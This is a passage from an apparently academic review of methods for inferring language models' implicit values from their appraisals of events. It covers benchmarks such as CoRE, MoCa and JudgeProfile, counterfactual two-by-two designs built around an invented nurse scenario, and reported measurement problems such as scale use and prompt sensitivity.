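GPT-4's error of 1.45 is about 2.10 when squared. If it overestimated every dimension by half a point on average, that bias would contribute only 0.25 of the total, or 12%, and the rest would come from misses in both directions. So even a sizeable bias could be hard to notice in these figures, and researchers would have to check the individual ratings to find it.

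Missing context could explain a consistent gap between a model's ratings and the narrators' own. Narrators remember things they didn't write down, and Ruder and colleagues found that both GPT-4 and human readers made larger errors on shorter texts, with little further improvement beyond 400 to 500 characters. Even a single fact can matter. Schäfer and colleagues had Llama rate 13,000 model-written stories of five sentences each, with and without information about which emotion the narrator felt. Knowing the emotion raised its ratings of how far events clashed with the narrator's standards by an average of 1.0 point for anger, 1.1 for guilt and 1.4 for shame. A researcher who compared the uninformed ratings with those of ashamed narrators might mistake the effect of this missing information for leniency about moral standards.

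Comparing the model with human readers of the same text would remove much of this problem, since those readers also lack the missing facts. But human readers have their own biases. The observers in *CAREBench* tended to think events were more urgent than the narrators did. They may also fill in missing details from their own values, so a gap between them and a model would show only how the model differs from a particular group of British and American volunteers. The same model might seem stricter or more lenient when compared with different volunteers.

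Disagreement among the readers also makes a model's ratings harder to interpret. Suppose five people estimate how wrong the nurse thought her action was, and two give a 1 out of 5 while three give a 5. The average is 3.4, so a model that gives a 5 appears to overestimate by 1.6 points even though it agrees with the majority. It might give a 5 because it puts more weight on rules, or because it gives whichever answer is most common.

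Models also use rating scales differently from people. Tak and Gratch found that GPT-4's ratings clustered near the ends of the scale, while people's were more often in the middle. On a scale from 0 to 10, GPT-4 might give a 9 to a serious breach that people rated 7, and a 1 to a trivial one that they rated 3. It would then seem harsher than people about serious breaches and more lenient about trivial ones, even if it ranked every event in the same order. Researchers could rescale the ratings to correct for this, or check whether the model also exaggerates judgments unrelated to values, such as how sudden an event was.

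The gap can also depend on how the model is prompted, and a gap that does can't reflect a stable set of priorities. When Ruder and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the writer's emotion before rating the appraisals, its pooled error for the writer's own responsibility rose from 1.03 to 2.26, while its error for the writer's standards fell from 1.14 to 0.89. In the stress questionnaire, GPT-4's ratings of control in the conflicts fell over time when the researchers asked one question at a time, but rose when they asked them all together.

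In principle, a researcher could easily rule out some of these explanations by using long accounts, recruiting many readers from several countries, rescaling the ratings and repeating the test with different prompts. Comparing stories that differ in only one feature, such as whether the nurse broke a rule, would show whether the gap appears only when a story involves rules.

But a gap that remained after all this would still have two possible explanations. A model that overestimates how guilty nurses feel about breaking rules may give rules a lot of weight itself, or it may have an exaggerated idea of nurses' scruples, perhaps learned from hospital dramas. The obvious way to decide between these explanations is to ask the model for its own judgment of the act, but a researcher who had that judgment would have little need to infer the model's values from the gap.

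## Language models rating events as if they were involved

When a model rates how an event looked to a stranger, its answer depends on what it assumes about that stranger. Researchers can try to avoid this by putting the model in the situation. For example, they might tell the model that it has just given a patient leftover tablets, then ask how responsible it felt. The model doesn't have to infer someone else's view, so its own priorities seem more likely to affect the rating.

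Bhattacharyya, Kuriabov and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models show fragile cognitive reasoning about human emotions*, collected first-person ratings because, they argue, a model judging someone else's appraisal brings in assumptions about that person's background and personality, including stereotypes. But their prompt begins "Imagine that you are a person, capable of feeling emotions" and tells the model to answer as that person, so the model is still answering for someone else, an unnamed human whose history isn't given.

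Human participants in such studies also have to imagine the event, but they imagine it happening to themselves. A nurse who pictures herself breaking the rule knows how her manager would react and whether she could afford to lose her job. A model has no manager or job, so it has to invent these details or do without them. Its own priorities might influence what it invents, but addressing it as "you" in the prompt doesn't ensure that they will.

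### Two versions of one benchmark

The ratings come from a benchmark called CoRE (Cognitive Reasoning for Emotions). In the 2025 version, six models rated 274 everyday events, and the researchers compared the results with a 1985 study of people. In the revised version, *Too Categorical to be Human*, eight models rated 270 events, and the researchers collected new ratings from people in the United States. They recruited 72 participants and excluded those who skipped too many events or failed attention checks, which left 41.

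Each prompt describes an event, such as eating your favourite food, names the emotion that "you" felt, and asks one question. CoRE covers 15 emotions and takes its 17 questions from the 1985 study. Several questions concern responsibility, control and effort, so CoRE covers agency and coping potential well. It is weaker on the dimensions that should reveal most about values, because no question asks how much the event mattered or whether anyone broke a rule. Two questions, on whether the cause of the emotion was fair and whether "you" felt cheated, come closest to norm compatibility.

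One result of the 2025 version still seems promising. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the emotion from a language model's ratings, and perceived unfairness was by far the best predictor of anger. If an event angers someone because it seems unfair, it presumably violates a standard they hold.

However, the prompt had already said that "you" were angry. A model that has learned that angry people usually feel wronged could give a high rating for unfairness without considering what happened. Yeo and Jaidka also suspected that the models in their prisoner's dilemma study linked anger with unfairness whatever the context. Apart from its link with anger, fairness explained little of the variation in most of the six models' ratings. In the 1985 study, by contrast, it was closely tied to pleasantness, which was the main thing that distinguished people's emotions.

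### Sharper categories than people's

The revised version examines whether models give each emotion a standard set of ratings. It treats each event as a point whose coordinates are its 17 ratings, so the events that involve guilt form one cloud of points and those that involve anger form another. The researchers compared clouds using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance the points in one cloud would have to move to match the other.

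They calculated this distance for all 105 pairs of emotions. To measure the spread within a single emotion, they repeatedly split its events into two random halves and calculated the distance between the halves. The separation ratio is then

separation = average distance between emotions ÷ average distance within an emotion.

A high ratio means events involving the same emotion get similar ratings and events involving different emotions don't. As a second test, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify each event's emotion from its 17 ratings. They scored it with macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the 15 emotions. Random guessing would score 0.07.

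| Who gave the ratings | Between emotions | Within an emotion | Separation ratio | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 3.60 | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.31 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 0.63 |
| GPT o4-mini | 5.36 | 2.57 | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.38 | 2.22 | 2.43 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.44 | 2.15 | 2.53 | 0.80 |

The other four models fall between QwQ 32B and Gemini 3.7 Flash on both the ratio and macro-F1. The models differ from people mostly in the second column. They rate events that share an emotion much more alike than people do, but place different emotions only about 15% further apart. People's categories also overlap more. The classifier mistook half of the disgust events for contempt and 47% of the shame events for guilt when using people's ratings, compared with 17% and 23% when using the models' ratings.

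Some of this could be noise in the human data, because on average only 3.7 people rated each event and their errors spread the points out. The researchers accounted for this in two ways, with quite different results. When they estimated the ratings an unlimited number of people would give, the human ratio rose only to 1.39, which would explain 8% to 16% of the gap, depending on the model. When they instead added human-sized errors to the models' ratings, the models' ratios fell to between 1.51 and 1.80, which removes more than half of the gap in every case. Macro-F1 was more robust, at 0.52 to 0.69 with the added errors. I would trust the direction of the difference between models and people more than its size.

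The emotion named in the prompt accounts for another part. When the prompt didn't name it, the models' ratios ranged from 1.47 to 2.01, still above the human ratio of about 1.3. This comparison probably makes the models look closer to people than they are, because only the people had seen the emotion.

Removing the emotion also showed how models interpret the events. Another model read their descriptions of how they felt and chose the closest of the 15 emotions, which matched the intended one for only 46% to 57% of events. It never chose contempt, and it chose anger for at most 36% of the events meant to cause anger. When its choice differed from the intended emotion, it was most often frustration. This difference is relevant to values because anger and contempt usually involve a judgment that someone has behaved badly, while a person can be frustrated by a locked door. There is no comparable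 figure for people, who might also have called some of these events frustrating.

### What a standard profile can hide

Suppose a model rates giving away the tablets and forgetting a friend's birthday, imagining that it feels guilty about each. It rates both high on responsibility and low on enjoyment. These ratings describe guilt, and would be much the same whether the model prioritized rules or kindness. To learn its priorities, a researcher needs to know which event the model rates as worse, and by how much.

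That information is in how ratings vary within an emotion, which is where the models' ratings vary least. The variance of a cloud of ratings is roughly proportional to the square of its spread. By that approximation, the variance of the models' ratings within an emotion was 36% to 60% of that of people's ratings, or 68% to 91% once the models' ratings included human-sized errors. So models distinguish between events that share an emotion, but their ratings would give a researcher less evidence of values than people's would.

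The researchers also asked which appraisal dimensions best distinguish pairs of emotions, such as pride and hope. They compared these answers with the dimensions that separated the two emotions in the same rater's ratings. The two rankings were almost unrelated for people, with an average correlation of 0.06, while for models the correlation ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. The models' higher correlations could reflect self-knowledge, but they would also be expected if a model used the same general knowledge about pride and hope for both tasks. A person's ratings depend on particular memories and concerns, which a general account of pride leaves out.

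A better prompt for measuring values would leave out the emotion. CoRE's events also suit this purpose poorly because the researchers wanted each one to fit its emotion clearly. Two people checked every draft and could replace any that was open to more than one interpretation. A case like the nurse's, which might make one person proud and another ashamed, would probably have been replaced.

### When every model gives the same answer

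Models also resemble one another. To compare them with people, the researchers randomly divided the human participants into eight groups, 300 times. For each emotion, they ranked the 17 dimensions by average rating for each model and human group, then measured agreement among the eight rankings on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The models scored 0.895 and the groups of people 0.617. The gap was largest for disgust (0.846 for models and 0.378 for people) and smallest for happiness (0.940 and 0.837).

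The groups had only about five people each, so their averages were noisy. When the researchers compared sets of ratings instead of rankings, the average distance was 2.37 between two models and 4.14 between two groups. Adding errors as large as the human ones to the models' ratings raised the distance between models to 3.76. Models were still closer to each other than the groups were for all 15 emotions, but the average gap had shrunk by nearly four-fifths.

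The 2025 version had emphasised disagreement, finding that most models appraised happiness, fear and sadness similarly but differed significantly on anger, shame and frustration. The two results are compatible, since models can differ reliably from each other and still differ less than people do.

Similar ratings make it hard to compare the values of different models. For a score to rank them reliably, the differences between models have to be large compared with the changes in each model's score from one test to another. One common way to express this is

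reliability = variance between models ÷ (variance between models + error variance).

Suppose rewording the questions shifts scores with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the reliability for people is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.16), or 0.8. If models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the reliability for models is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.16), or 0.2, and most of the apparent differences between models would come from the wording.

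Models with quite different priorities could agree that guilt involves responsibility and little enjoyment. CoRE's comparison also averages over all the events for an emotion, so it would miss a disagreement between two models about which of those events were worst. Shared priorities might still explain the agreement, since developers train models on overlapping texts and often fine-tune them towards similar ideals.

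### Changing the person in the prompt

If a model's first-person ratings came from its own point of view, they should differ from its ratings of the same event when it happens to someone else. The researchers tested this by replacing "Imagine that you are a person" with "Consider a person" and rewording the questions to match. For GPT-5.6 Luna and three other models, ratings didn't change significantly for any of the 255 combinations of emotion and dimension. They changed significantly for one combination in Gemini 3.7 Flash, ten each in DeepSeek R1 and Phi-4, and 38 in Muse Glimmer 30B.

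Where ratings changed, models rated unpleasant events as less demanding when they happened to somebody else. All 21 significant changes in the two questions about effort went in this direction. Muse Glimmer also gave lower ratings for being cheated in events involving boredom, contempt and guilt. However, each emotion had only about 17 events, so the tests could easily have missed small shifts. The results suggest that most of these models rate an event described in the first person much as they would if it happened to somebody else.

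This fits what Tak and Gratch found for GPT-4, which agreed more with the average reader than with the writer on 20 of 21 appraisal dimensions. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. On goal relevance, GPT-4 scored 0.665 with the average reader and 0.427 with the writer. The corresponding scores were 0.717 and 0.582 for the writer's own standards, and 0.751 and 0.603 for social norms.

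Part of this gap arises because an average of five readers' ratings contains less noise than one writer's ratings, so it is easier to match. The average reader also agreed with the writers little better than GPT-4 did, at 0.474, 0.578 and 0.623 on these three dimensions, so GPT-4 and the readers may have lacked the same facts. The study didn't ask GPT-4 to imagine being the writer, so it can't show what difference that would have made.

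CoRE also tests stronger changes of role. When the prompt described a person from the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark or Japan, no model's ratings changed detectably, although people from different cultures often appraise the same situation differently. Descriptions of personality had a much larger effect. The table gives the share of the 255 combinations for which ratings differed significantly from a model's usual ones, averaged over the eight models.

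| Trait in the prompt | High level | Low level |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4% | 47% |
| Agreeableness | 15% | 53% |
| Conscientiousness | 17% | 52% |
| Extraversion | 20% | 26% |
| Neuroticism | 47% | 49% |

Telling a model to be open to experience hardly changed its ratings, so its usual answers probably already resemble those of an open person and, to a lesser extent, an agreeable and conscientious one. This is some evidence that the unnamed "person" in the standard prompt has particular personality traits.

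The models gave different answers when a prompt described someone anxious or disagreeable, so the nationality result can't mean that they keep their own views whatever role a prompt gives them. They probably associate these personality traits with particular ways of appraising events and don't make similar associations with nationality, at least for these everyday events. To measure a model's own priorities, a researcher would have to find ratings that stay the same across such roles, or justify giving the standard prompt special treatment.

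The uniformity of the ratings could come from different stages of training. *Too Categorical to be Human* suggests that many writers describe the same typical causes for an emotion, so a model could learn a standard profile from their descriptions. Fine-tuning could also contribute, because earlier research found that it can make a model's answers less varied. To examine fine-tuning's role, the researchers gave the same questions to six successive stages of the open model Olmo 3 7B, from pretraining to the finished assistant.

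Models at early stages of training can't reliably follow an instruction to answer with a number, so the researchers took whichever of the 11 points on the scale the model gave the highest probability as its rating. The same technique could help trace where a model's values come from. If a model's ratings of rule-breaking became much stricter only after fine-tuning, its developers' choices would be a more likely cause than the texts it first learned from.

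### A tendency to see people as powerless

Models may also have an outlook that affects how they appraise all kinds of events. In *Aware Yet Biased*, Tak, Gratch and Scherer (2025) looked for such an outlook in GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0. Tak's summary, *Investigating Emotional Reasoning and Appraisal Bias in LLMs* (2025), describes two studies. In the first, the models read 5,636 accounts of emotional experiences in English, French and German. The models predicted most of the writers' appraisals well but did little better than chance on control and power.

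The second study used accounts collected to show how individuals differ in their appraisals. Both models appraised events much as a person would who is agreeable and emotionally competent but has little power, low satisfaction with life and little confidence in their own abilities. Adding information about personality to the prompt weakened this bias inconsistently, and the two models responded differently.

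This is the most direct evidence that models have an appraisal tendency of their own, since it appeared in both models and across many events. But it mostly concerns coping potential, the dimension least informative about values. The models might also underestimate people's power simply because short accounts leave out much of what the writer could rely on, which would fit the near-random results for control in the first study.

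The agreeableness part of the profile wouldn't show which of the nurse's colleagues a model resembles, even though agreeableness sounds closer to a value such as benevolence. A person can be pleasant to everyone and still care more about rules than about a patient's needs.

### Tasks the model has carried out

In all these studies, researchers ask a model to imagine events that never happened to it. In *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), twelve models instead rated tasks they had done themselves. The 38 kinds of task included chess puzzles, coding, translation and moral questions. After answering, a model rated from 1 to 10 its understanding, ability and self-esteem, how much effort the task took, how pleasant it was and how relevant it was to the model's goals. It rated its confidence last.

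The researchers then checked which ratings predicted wrong answers, and for most models, effort or ability did this better than confidence. The researchers measured a rating's accuracy as the chance that a correct answer was rated more favourably than an incorrect one, so random guessing would score 50%. In one comparison on a subset of the tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ability ratings and a Qwen model's effort ratings both scored 89%. Pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance added almost nothing to the predictions.

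Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, and effort ratings still helped predict errors after the researchers controlled for task difficulty and answer length. We would expect both results if models had some information about their own performance, but models could also have learned which kinds of question are usually hard. The researchers leave open whether the ratings involve introspection.

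The goal relevance ratings may still be meaningful despite their weak result, because importance need not predict success. A person can fail at something that matters a great deal to them. Researchers can check an effort rating against whether the answer was right, but this study provides no such check for goal relevance.

It is also unclear which goal the models' ratings referred to, because the researchers deliberately left "goal" undefined. A model asked to fix a program could have rated how far the task served the user's goal, its developer's aim that it be helpful, or its instruction to finish the task. A goal relevance rating of eight could reflect any of these, so someone hoping to infer values would need to separate them, for example with tasks in which following the user's instruction would harm someone else.

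## Experiments that change one feature of an event or of the model

Researchers can write two versions of an event that differ in one respect, such as whether a nurse broke a rule, and have a model rate both. This holds the model's other beliefs, its use of the scale and its role in the prompt largely constant, so if the ratings differ reliably, the change must have caused the difference. The method works better with models than with people, because a person remembers the first version when rating the second, whereas a model can rate each in a new conversation.

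### A two-by-two version of the nurse's case

Suppose the patient cannot afford his tablets and the nurse sets out to get him some. She either asks the pharmacy for an emergency supply, which the rules allow, or takes the leftover tablets from the cupboard. When she returns, the patient is either still there and gets his medicine, or has already gone home. A model rates how acceptable her conduct was, from 1 to 9. These mean ratings are invented:

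| | Patient helped | Patient not helped |
|---|---|---|
| Rule kept | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Rule broken | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The nurse has the same motive in all four versions. Otherwise, readers of the version where she breaks the rule and nobody benefits would have to guess why she took the tablets, and some might assume she wanted to sell them.

The effect of the rule is the average rating when she keeps it minus the average when she breaks it:

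(8.0 + 6.0) ÷ 2 − (5.5 + 2.5) ÷ 2 = 7.0 − 4.0 = 3.0.

The effect of helping is the average rating when the patient gets his medicine minus the average when he doesn't:

(8.0 + 5.5) ÷ 2 − (6.0 + 2.5) ÷ 2 = 6.75 − 4.25 = 2.5.

The two features also interact. Helping adds 3.0 points when the nurse breaks the rule but only 2.0 when she keeps it. In the model's ratings, helping may partly excuse the breach. But the scale stops at 9, which also leaves less room for helping to raise an already high rating.

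With many scenarios, researchers would estimate all of this together by regression. For version *i* of scenario *j*, the rating is

*r*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *β*<sub>0</sub> − *β*<sub>rule</sub>*B*<sub>*i*</sub> + *β*<sub>help</sub>*H*<sub>*i*</sub> + *β*<sub>both</sub>*B*<sub>*i*</sub>*H*<sub>*i*</sub> + *u*<sub>*j*</sub> + *ε*<sub>*ij*</sub>.

*B* is ½ if the character breaks the rule and −½ if not, and *H* is ½ if someone gets help and −½ if not. With these codes, the three coefficients for the nurse's case are the 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0 just calculated, and *β*<sub>0</sub> is the average of the four ratings, 5.5. The random term *u*<sub>*j*</sub> lets all versions of one scenario have higher or lower ratings than those of another, and *ε*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the remaining variation.

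It is tempting to conclude that this model puts 1.2 times as much weight on rules as on helping, because 3.0 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2. But each effect is a weight multiplied by the size of the feature. If *b* is the seriousness of the breach and *h* is the amount of help, then

*β*<sub>rule</sub> ÷ *β*<sub>help</sub> = (*w*<sub>rule</sub> ÷ *w*<sub>help</sub>) × (*b* ÷ *h*).

A researcher could get almost any ratio by making the breach more serious or the patient more ill.

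Comparing the model with a group of people solves part of this problem. Suppose people rate the same four versions and the effects are 2.0 for the rule and 3.0 for helping, a ratio of 0.67. If the model's estimates of how serious the breach is and how much the tablets help match the people's, *b* ÷ *h* is the same for both, and dividing one ratio by the other removes it. Since 1.2 ÷ 0.67 = 1.8, the model puts 1.8 times as much weight on rules, relative to helping, as these people do. If the model spread its ratings twice as widely, both of its effects would double and their ratio would stay the same.

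The features still need to be roughly similar in strength. If the patient needed only a throat lozenge, the effect of helping might be 0.1, and a small error in that number would change the ratio greatly. Researchers also need many scenarios, because a result from one hospital scenario could reflect what a model believes about medicines instead of how it weighs rules in general.

Economists use a similar ratio to estimate how much people would pay for something. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) applies this method to models, which chose between options that differed in price and in features such as the floor and access to a club. People valued each additional floor at about HK$22, and every model valued it at much less. The models also tended to favour either option A or option B, whatever it offered, so researchers who use choices or paired comparisons should swap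 the order of the options.

### What existing experiments have varied

For *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024), Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues built sets of matched stories from a template. A story might begin with Amy applying to college. Three more sentences state which of two colleges she wants to attend, whether she thinks she can influence the decision, and which college accepts her. Each of the three has two versions, which makes eight possible stories, and acceptance by the same college can be good news in one story and bad news in another.

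Ten background stories varied goals and control in this way, and ten others varied how safe and how expected an outcome was. Combining the stories with different questions, and with or without a picture of the character's face, produced 1,280 test items. The researchers collected about 20 answers to each item, from 567 people in total, and compared them with the answers of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5.

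Some questions gave the outcome, Amy's emotion and her sense of control, and the task was to infer which college she had wanted. Individual people chose the majority's answer 86% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 71% of the time when it answered immediately and 89% when it reasoned step by step. Claude was better than individual people at inferring whether a character felt in control (87% against 73%) but worse at inferring whether a character felt safe (61% against 70%).

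These are third-person judgments about a character's momentary goals, so they don't show what the models would prioritise. Researchers could adapt the template by leaving out the character's goal and asking for the model's own view of what happened. The researchers would need to check that readers notice the feature they meant to vary. In the stories about safety and expectedness, the emotion that theory predicted was the one most people chose in only 41% of cases, though individuals agreed with the majority 69% of the time.

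In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked models for their own judgments of 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers: 144 about what caused an outcome and 62 about whether an act was morally permissible. They also collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story from people, and experts recorded which features each story had. To estimate a feature's effect, the researchers took the average probability of a "yes" in stories with the feature and subtracted the average in stories without it. They call these differences "implicit tendencies", which is close to what this report means by implicit values.

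The best model, GPT-4, gave the same answer as people (yes, no or ambiguous) to only 42% of the moral stories. The effects of individual features are more informative than this figure:

| Feature of the moral story | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The act benefits the person who does it | More acceptable | Less acceptable to ChatGPT and GPT-4, but apparently more acceptable to Claude v1 |
| The harm would have happened anyway | Often less bad | Much more acceptable to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude v1 |
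| The person uses physical force, such as a push | Less acceptable | Less acceptable only to ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| The harm is a means to the good result, not a side effect | Less acceptable | No clear effect in any model |

A model could answer differently from people because it misread the story, so the researchers asked four models to explain some of their differing answers. In ten stories about causes, the small model text-curie-001 got the facts wrong in eight of its explanations, while GPT-4 got them right in all ten. GPT-4's disagreement with people is therefore better evidence of different priorities than text-curie-001's.

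The weakness of *MoCa* is that its stories were written for other experiments. Two stories that differ in whether the actor or only others benefit may also differ in many other ways, including the number of lives at stake. With 62 moral stories, these differences may not average out. Some of the effects, including that of benefiting oneself, also changed with the prompt.

### Newer models and matched versions

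Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, avoid most of this problem by comparing edited versions of the same dilemma. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The edited versions state the benefit of breaking the rule (for example, that it would prevent greater loss of life), describe the victims' suffering vividly, or make the victims members of "your family". The researchers measured how much each edit changed the probability that a model would choose to break the rule, using 22 models and 302 dilemmas. They asked each question 60 times, varying its wording and the order of the answers.

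Almost every model became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Initially strict models shifted about as much as lenient ones. In the regression, a model's average strictness (*β*<sub>0</sub>) was a weak predictor of how much it responded to each feature.

The researchers also put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of any dilemma. Their probability of breaking the rule rose by 12 percentage points when the victims were family, 11 when the text described the victims' suffering and 8 when it spelled out the benefit. On average, the models showed the reverse order, responding most to the benefit and least to family. Replacing strangers with family comes close to Schwartz's distinction between the values of universalism and benevolence. A model that responds less than people do to this edit may give less priority to those close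 to it, although it is unclear what "your family" means to a language model.

Models that gave similar answers to people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond similarly to the edits. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals, but the sizes of its shifts correlated with theirs across dilemmas at only 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the edit. OpenHermes 2.5 agreed with people on only 35% of the originals but had higher correlations, at 0.52 for stated benefits and 0.61 for suffering. These correlations are rough because there were only 20 dilemmas.

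Sauter and Schirmer changed one feature at a time, so they could not estimate interactions. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) used a full two-by-two design in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, though they varied gender rather than values. They had GPT-4o rewrite 11,270 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using every combination of a male or female narrator and a male or female second person. Four models then judged whether the narrator was at fault. The researchers fitted a regression much like the one above to the odds of an at-fault verdict, with a random term for each post.

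All four models favoured women. Making the narrator a woman lowered the narrator's odds of being blamed by 9% to 52%, and making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. In one conflict, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because of the cost. Three models sided with him when his partner was a man and against him when his partner was a woman.

In that example, changing one word changes both a person's gender and the type of couple, from gay to straight. If models judged same-sex couples differently, their judgments of the versions with two men or two women would differ from those of the mixed versions. The interaction in the two-by-two design measures this difference. It was small and not significant for any model, but the estimate covers all the conflicts, not just those between couples.

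Few verdicts changed, despite the large odds ratios. For GPT-5 mini, making the second person a woman multiplied the odds of blame by 9.2, but altering either person's gender changed only 10.7% of its verdicts. Most conflicts had an obvious verdict, and multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises a 1% chance of blame only to about 8.5%. Ratings on a scale can show shifts too small to change a yes-or-no verdict, which is one reason to use appraisals in such experiments.

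Appraisals might also help explain the shift. Sharma and colleagues asked the models about the other person and found that changing that person's gender could alter how sympathetic, reasonable, harmed or in need of protection they seemed. If a model judges that the woman suffered more harm, its estimate of the facts has changed (*b* or *h* in the nurse's case), but the weight it gives to harm need not have. The relationship between these answers and the verdicts varied by model, so Sharma and colleagues did not settle on one explanation.

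### Changes that should and should not matter

A small effect might mean that a model gives a feature little weight, or that it didn't process the feature. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports a test that reworded 30 moral scenarios to change their meaning while keeping the text similar. People gave an average rating of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before "buying things for themselves". When the person did so before "buying food for their children", the average fell to −0.32. GPT-4o mini's rating rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81. The model may put no weight on feeding children, or it may have responded to a familiar sentence about paying debts without processing how it ended. Its two ratings can't distinguish these explanations, but asking it who went without food would help.

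Models can also have the opposite problem and respond to details with no moral significance. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tested this by adding positive, negative or neutral material that had no bearing on the moral question. Negative material tended to make models more likely to call another person's action wrong, and positive material tended to make them more likely to call it good. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not control for this effect. All of their edits gave a reason to break the rule, so the emotional tone of the added words could explain some of the shifts they measured.

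*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) included such a control in an experiment on choices. Four small models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between pairs of options, such as two drugs with low, medium or high efficacy, safety, durability and patient adherence. Neither option was better on everything, so every choice required a trade-off. A regression fitted to 400 problems correctly predicted 80% of the choices in 100 new ones.

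The researchers then replaced durability with something irrelevant, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. According to the regression, these were the main reason for fewer than 2% of choices. The regression also has an advantage over asking models which attribute mattered most, since their answers matched the regression's only 61% of the time.

In the nurse's case, an equivalent control would be to change the colour of the cupboard. If painting it green changed the acceptability rating by half a point, a half-point effect for the rule would be very weak evidence that the rule itself matters to the rating.

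### The closest thing to a direct study

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to estimating models' values from their appraisals, although its models judged chatbot answers instead of events. Developers often use a model to judge which of two answers is better, and different models often disagree. Cao and colleagues wanted to know whether the judges see different qualities in the answers or weigh the same qualities differently. This is the same question as whether the nurse's colleagues differ in their beliefs or values.

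In one study, 21 models compared 50,013 pairs of answers. Each model chose the better answer in a pair and, separately, compared the two on 87 attributes, including clarity, correctness and level of detail. In one pair, about exercising at home, 19 of the models split 8 to 11 over which answer was better. Yet all 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent judgment on insight found the first more insightful. Across all pairs, when two models preferred different answers, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons.

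The researchers then estimated each model's priorities with a logistic regression,

P(model prefers answer A) = *σ*(*b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>87</sub>*d*<sub>87</sub>),

where each *d* records which answer has more of an attribute, each *w* is the weight of that attribute, *b* is a constant and *σ* converts the total into a probability. The weights were very stable. When the researchers estimated them from separate halves of the data, the reliability was between 0.91 and 0.99 for every model. Between different models, the weights correlated at only 0.61 on average. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and Gemma 4 31B gave more to following instructions than to correctness.

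Those differences could still come from how each model judged the answers' attributes. To check, Cao and colleagues fitted every model's choices to one shared set of attribute judgments. The weights differed about as much as before, with an average correlation of 0.58, and predicted the choices equally well. This is good evidence that language models have stable priorities that differ from model to model, and that researchers can estimate these priorities without asking the models about them.

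It is weaker evidence about values, because a preference for empathetic answers may be a taste in writing style and doesn't show that a model would put a patient's needs above a rule. Cao and colleagues also didn't vary the attributes one at a time. Detailed answers tend to be long, for instance, so a weight on detail could partly reflect a preference for length. Agreement was high on average but lower for some of the attributes that matter most. When two models preferred different answers, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64% of the time.

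Researchers could apply the method to events fairly easily. They could ask a model to compare two versions of the nurse's case on how serious the breach was and how much the patient benefited, and then to choose the version in which she acted more acceptably. If they also controlled which features changed, they could estimate how much weight a model gives each feature and check that different models compare the features in the same way.

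### Giving a model a known value

Nobody knows a model's true values, so researchers have nothing to check even a careful estimate against. One way around this is to give a model a particular value and see whether its appraisals reveal that value.

*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) shows that a short prompt can give a model a chosen value. The prompt told each of seven models to imagine being a person who "greatly values" one of Schwartz's ten values, and briefly defined that value. The models then answered more than five million questions in total, from questionnaires about values, personality and behaviour. To compare a model with people, the researchers combined its answers under the ten prompts into a simulated population. The simulated population matched people most closely when it also included answers given without a value prompt, which represented people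 with no dominant value.

The relations between values in these populations resembled those in human data, with similarity scores of around 0.8 out of 1. The links between values and behaviour matched the human data less closely. Averaged over five questionnaires, the correlation with the human pattern ranged from 0.46 for Llama 3 8B to 0.68 for Qwen3 235B. The correlation was highest for a game about giving to charity and lowest for a scale of everyday helpfulness.

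None of these questionnaires asked for appraisals of events, and some may be easy to pass. A model that has just read that it values wealth doesn't need much insight to agree that it wants to be rich. An appraisal test would be harder, because the nurse's story never mentions conformity or benevolence. If the method works, the effects from the two-by-two experiment should change roughly like this (the numbers are again invented):

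| Value in the prompt | Effect of the rule | Effect of helping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Conformity | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Benevolence | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Self-direction | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Self-direction lies opposite conformity on Schwartz's circle of values, so prompting a model to value self-direction should make the rule matter less. Events that don't bear on the prompted value should get the same ratings as before. If a model told to value conformity also rated a family's being unable to heat its home as more upsetting, the prompt would have made its ratings harsher or more emotional in general.

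Researchers could run this as a blind test. An analyst would receive ratings from ten copies of a model, each prompted with a different value, and try to match the copies to the values. Random guessing would get one match right on average. Mistaking conformity for tradition, a neighbouring value, would be a smaller error than mistaking it for stimulation.

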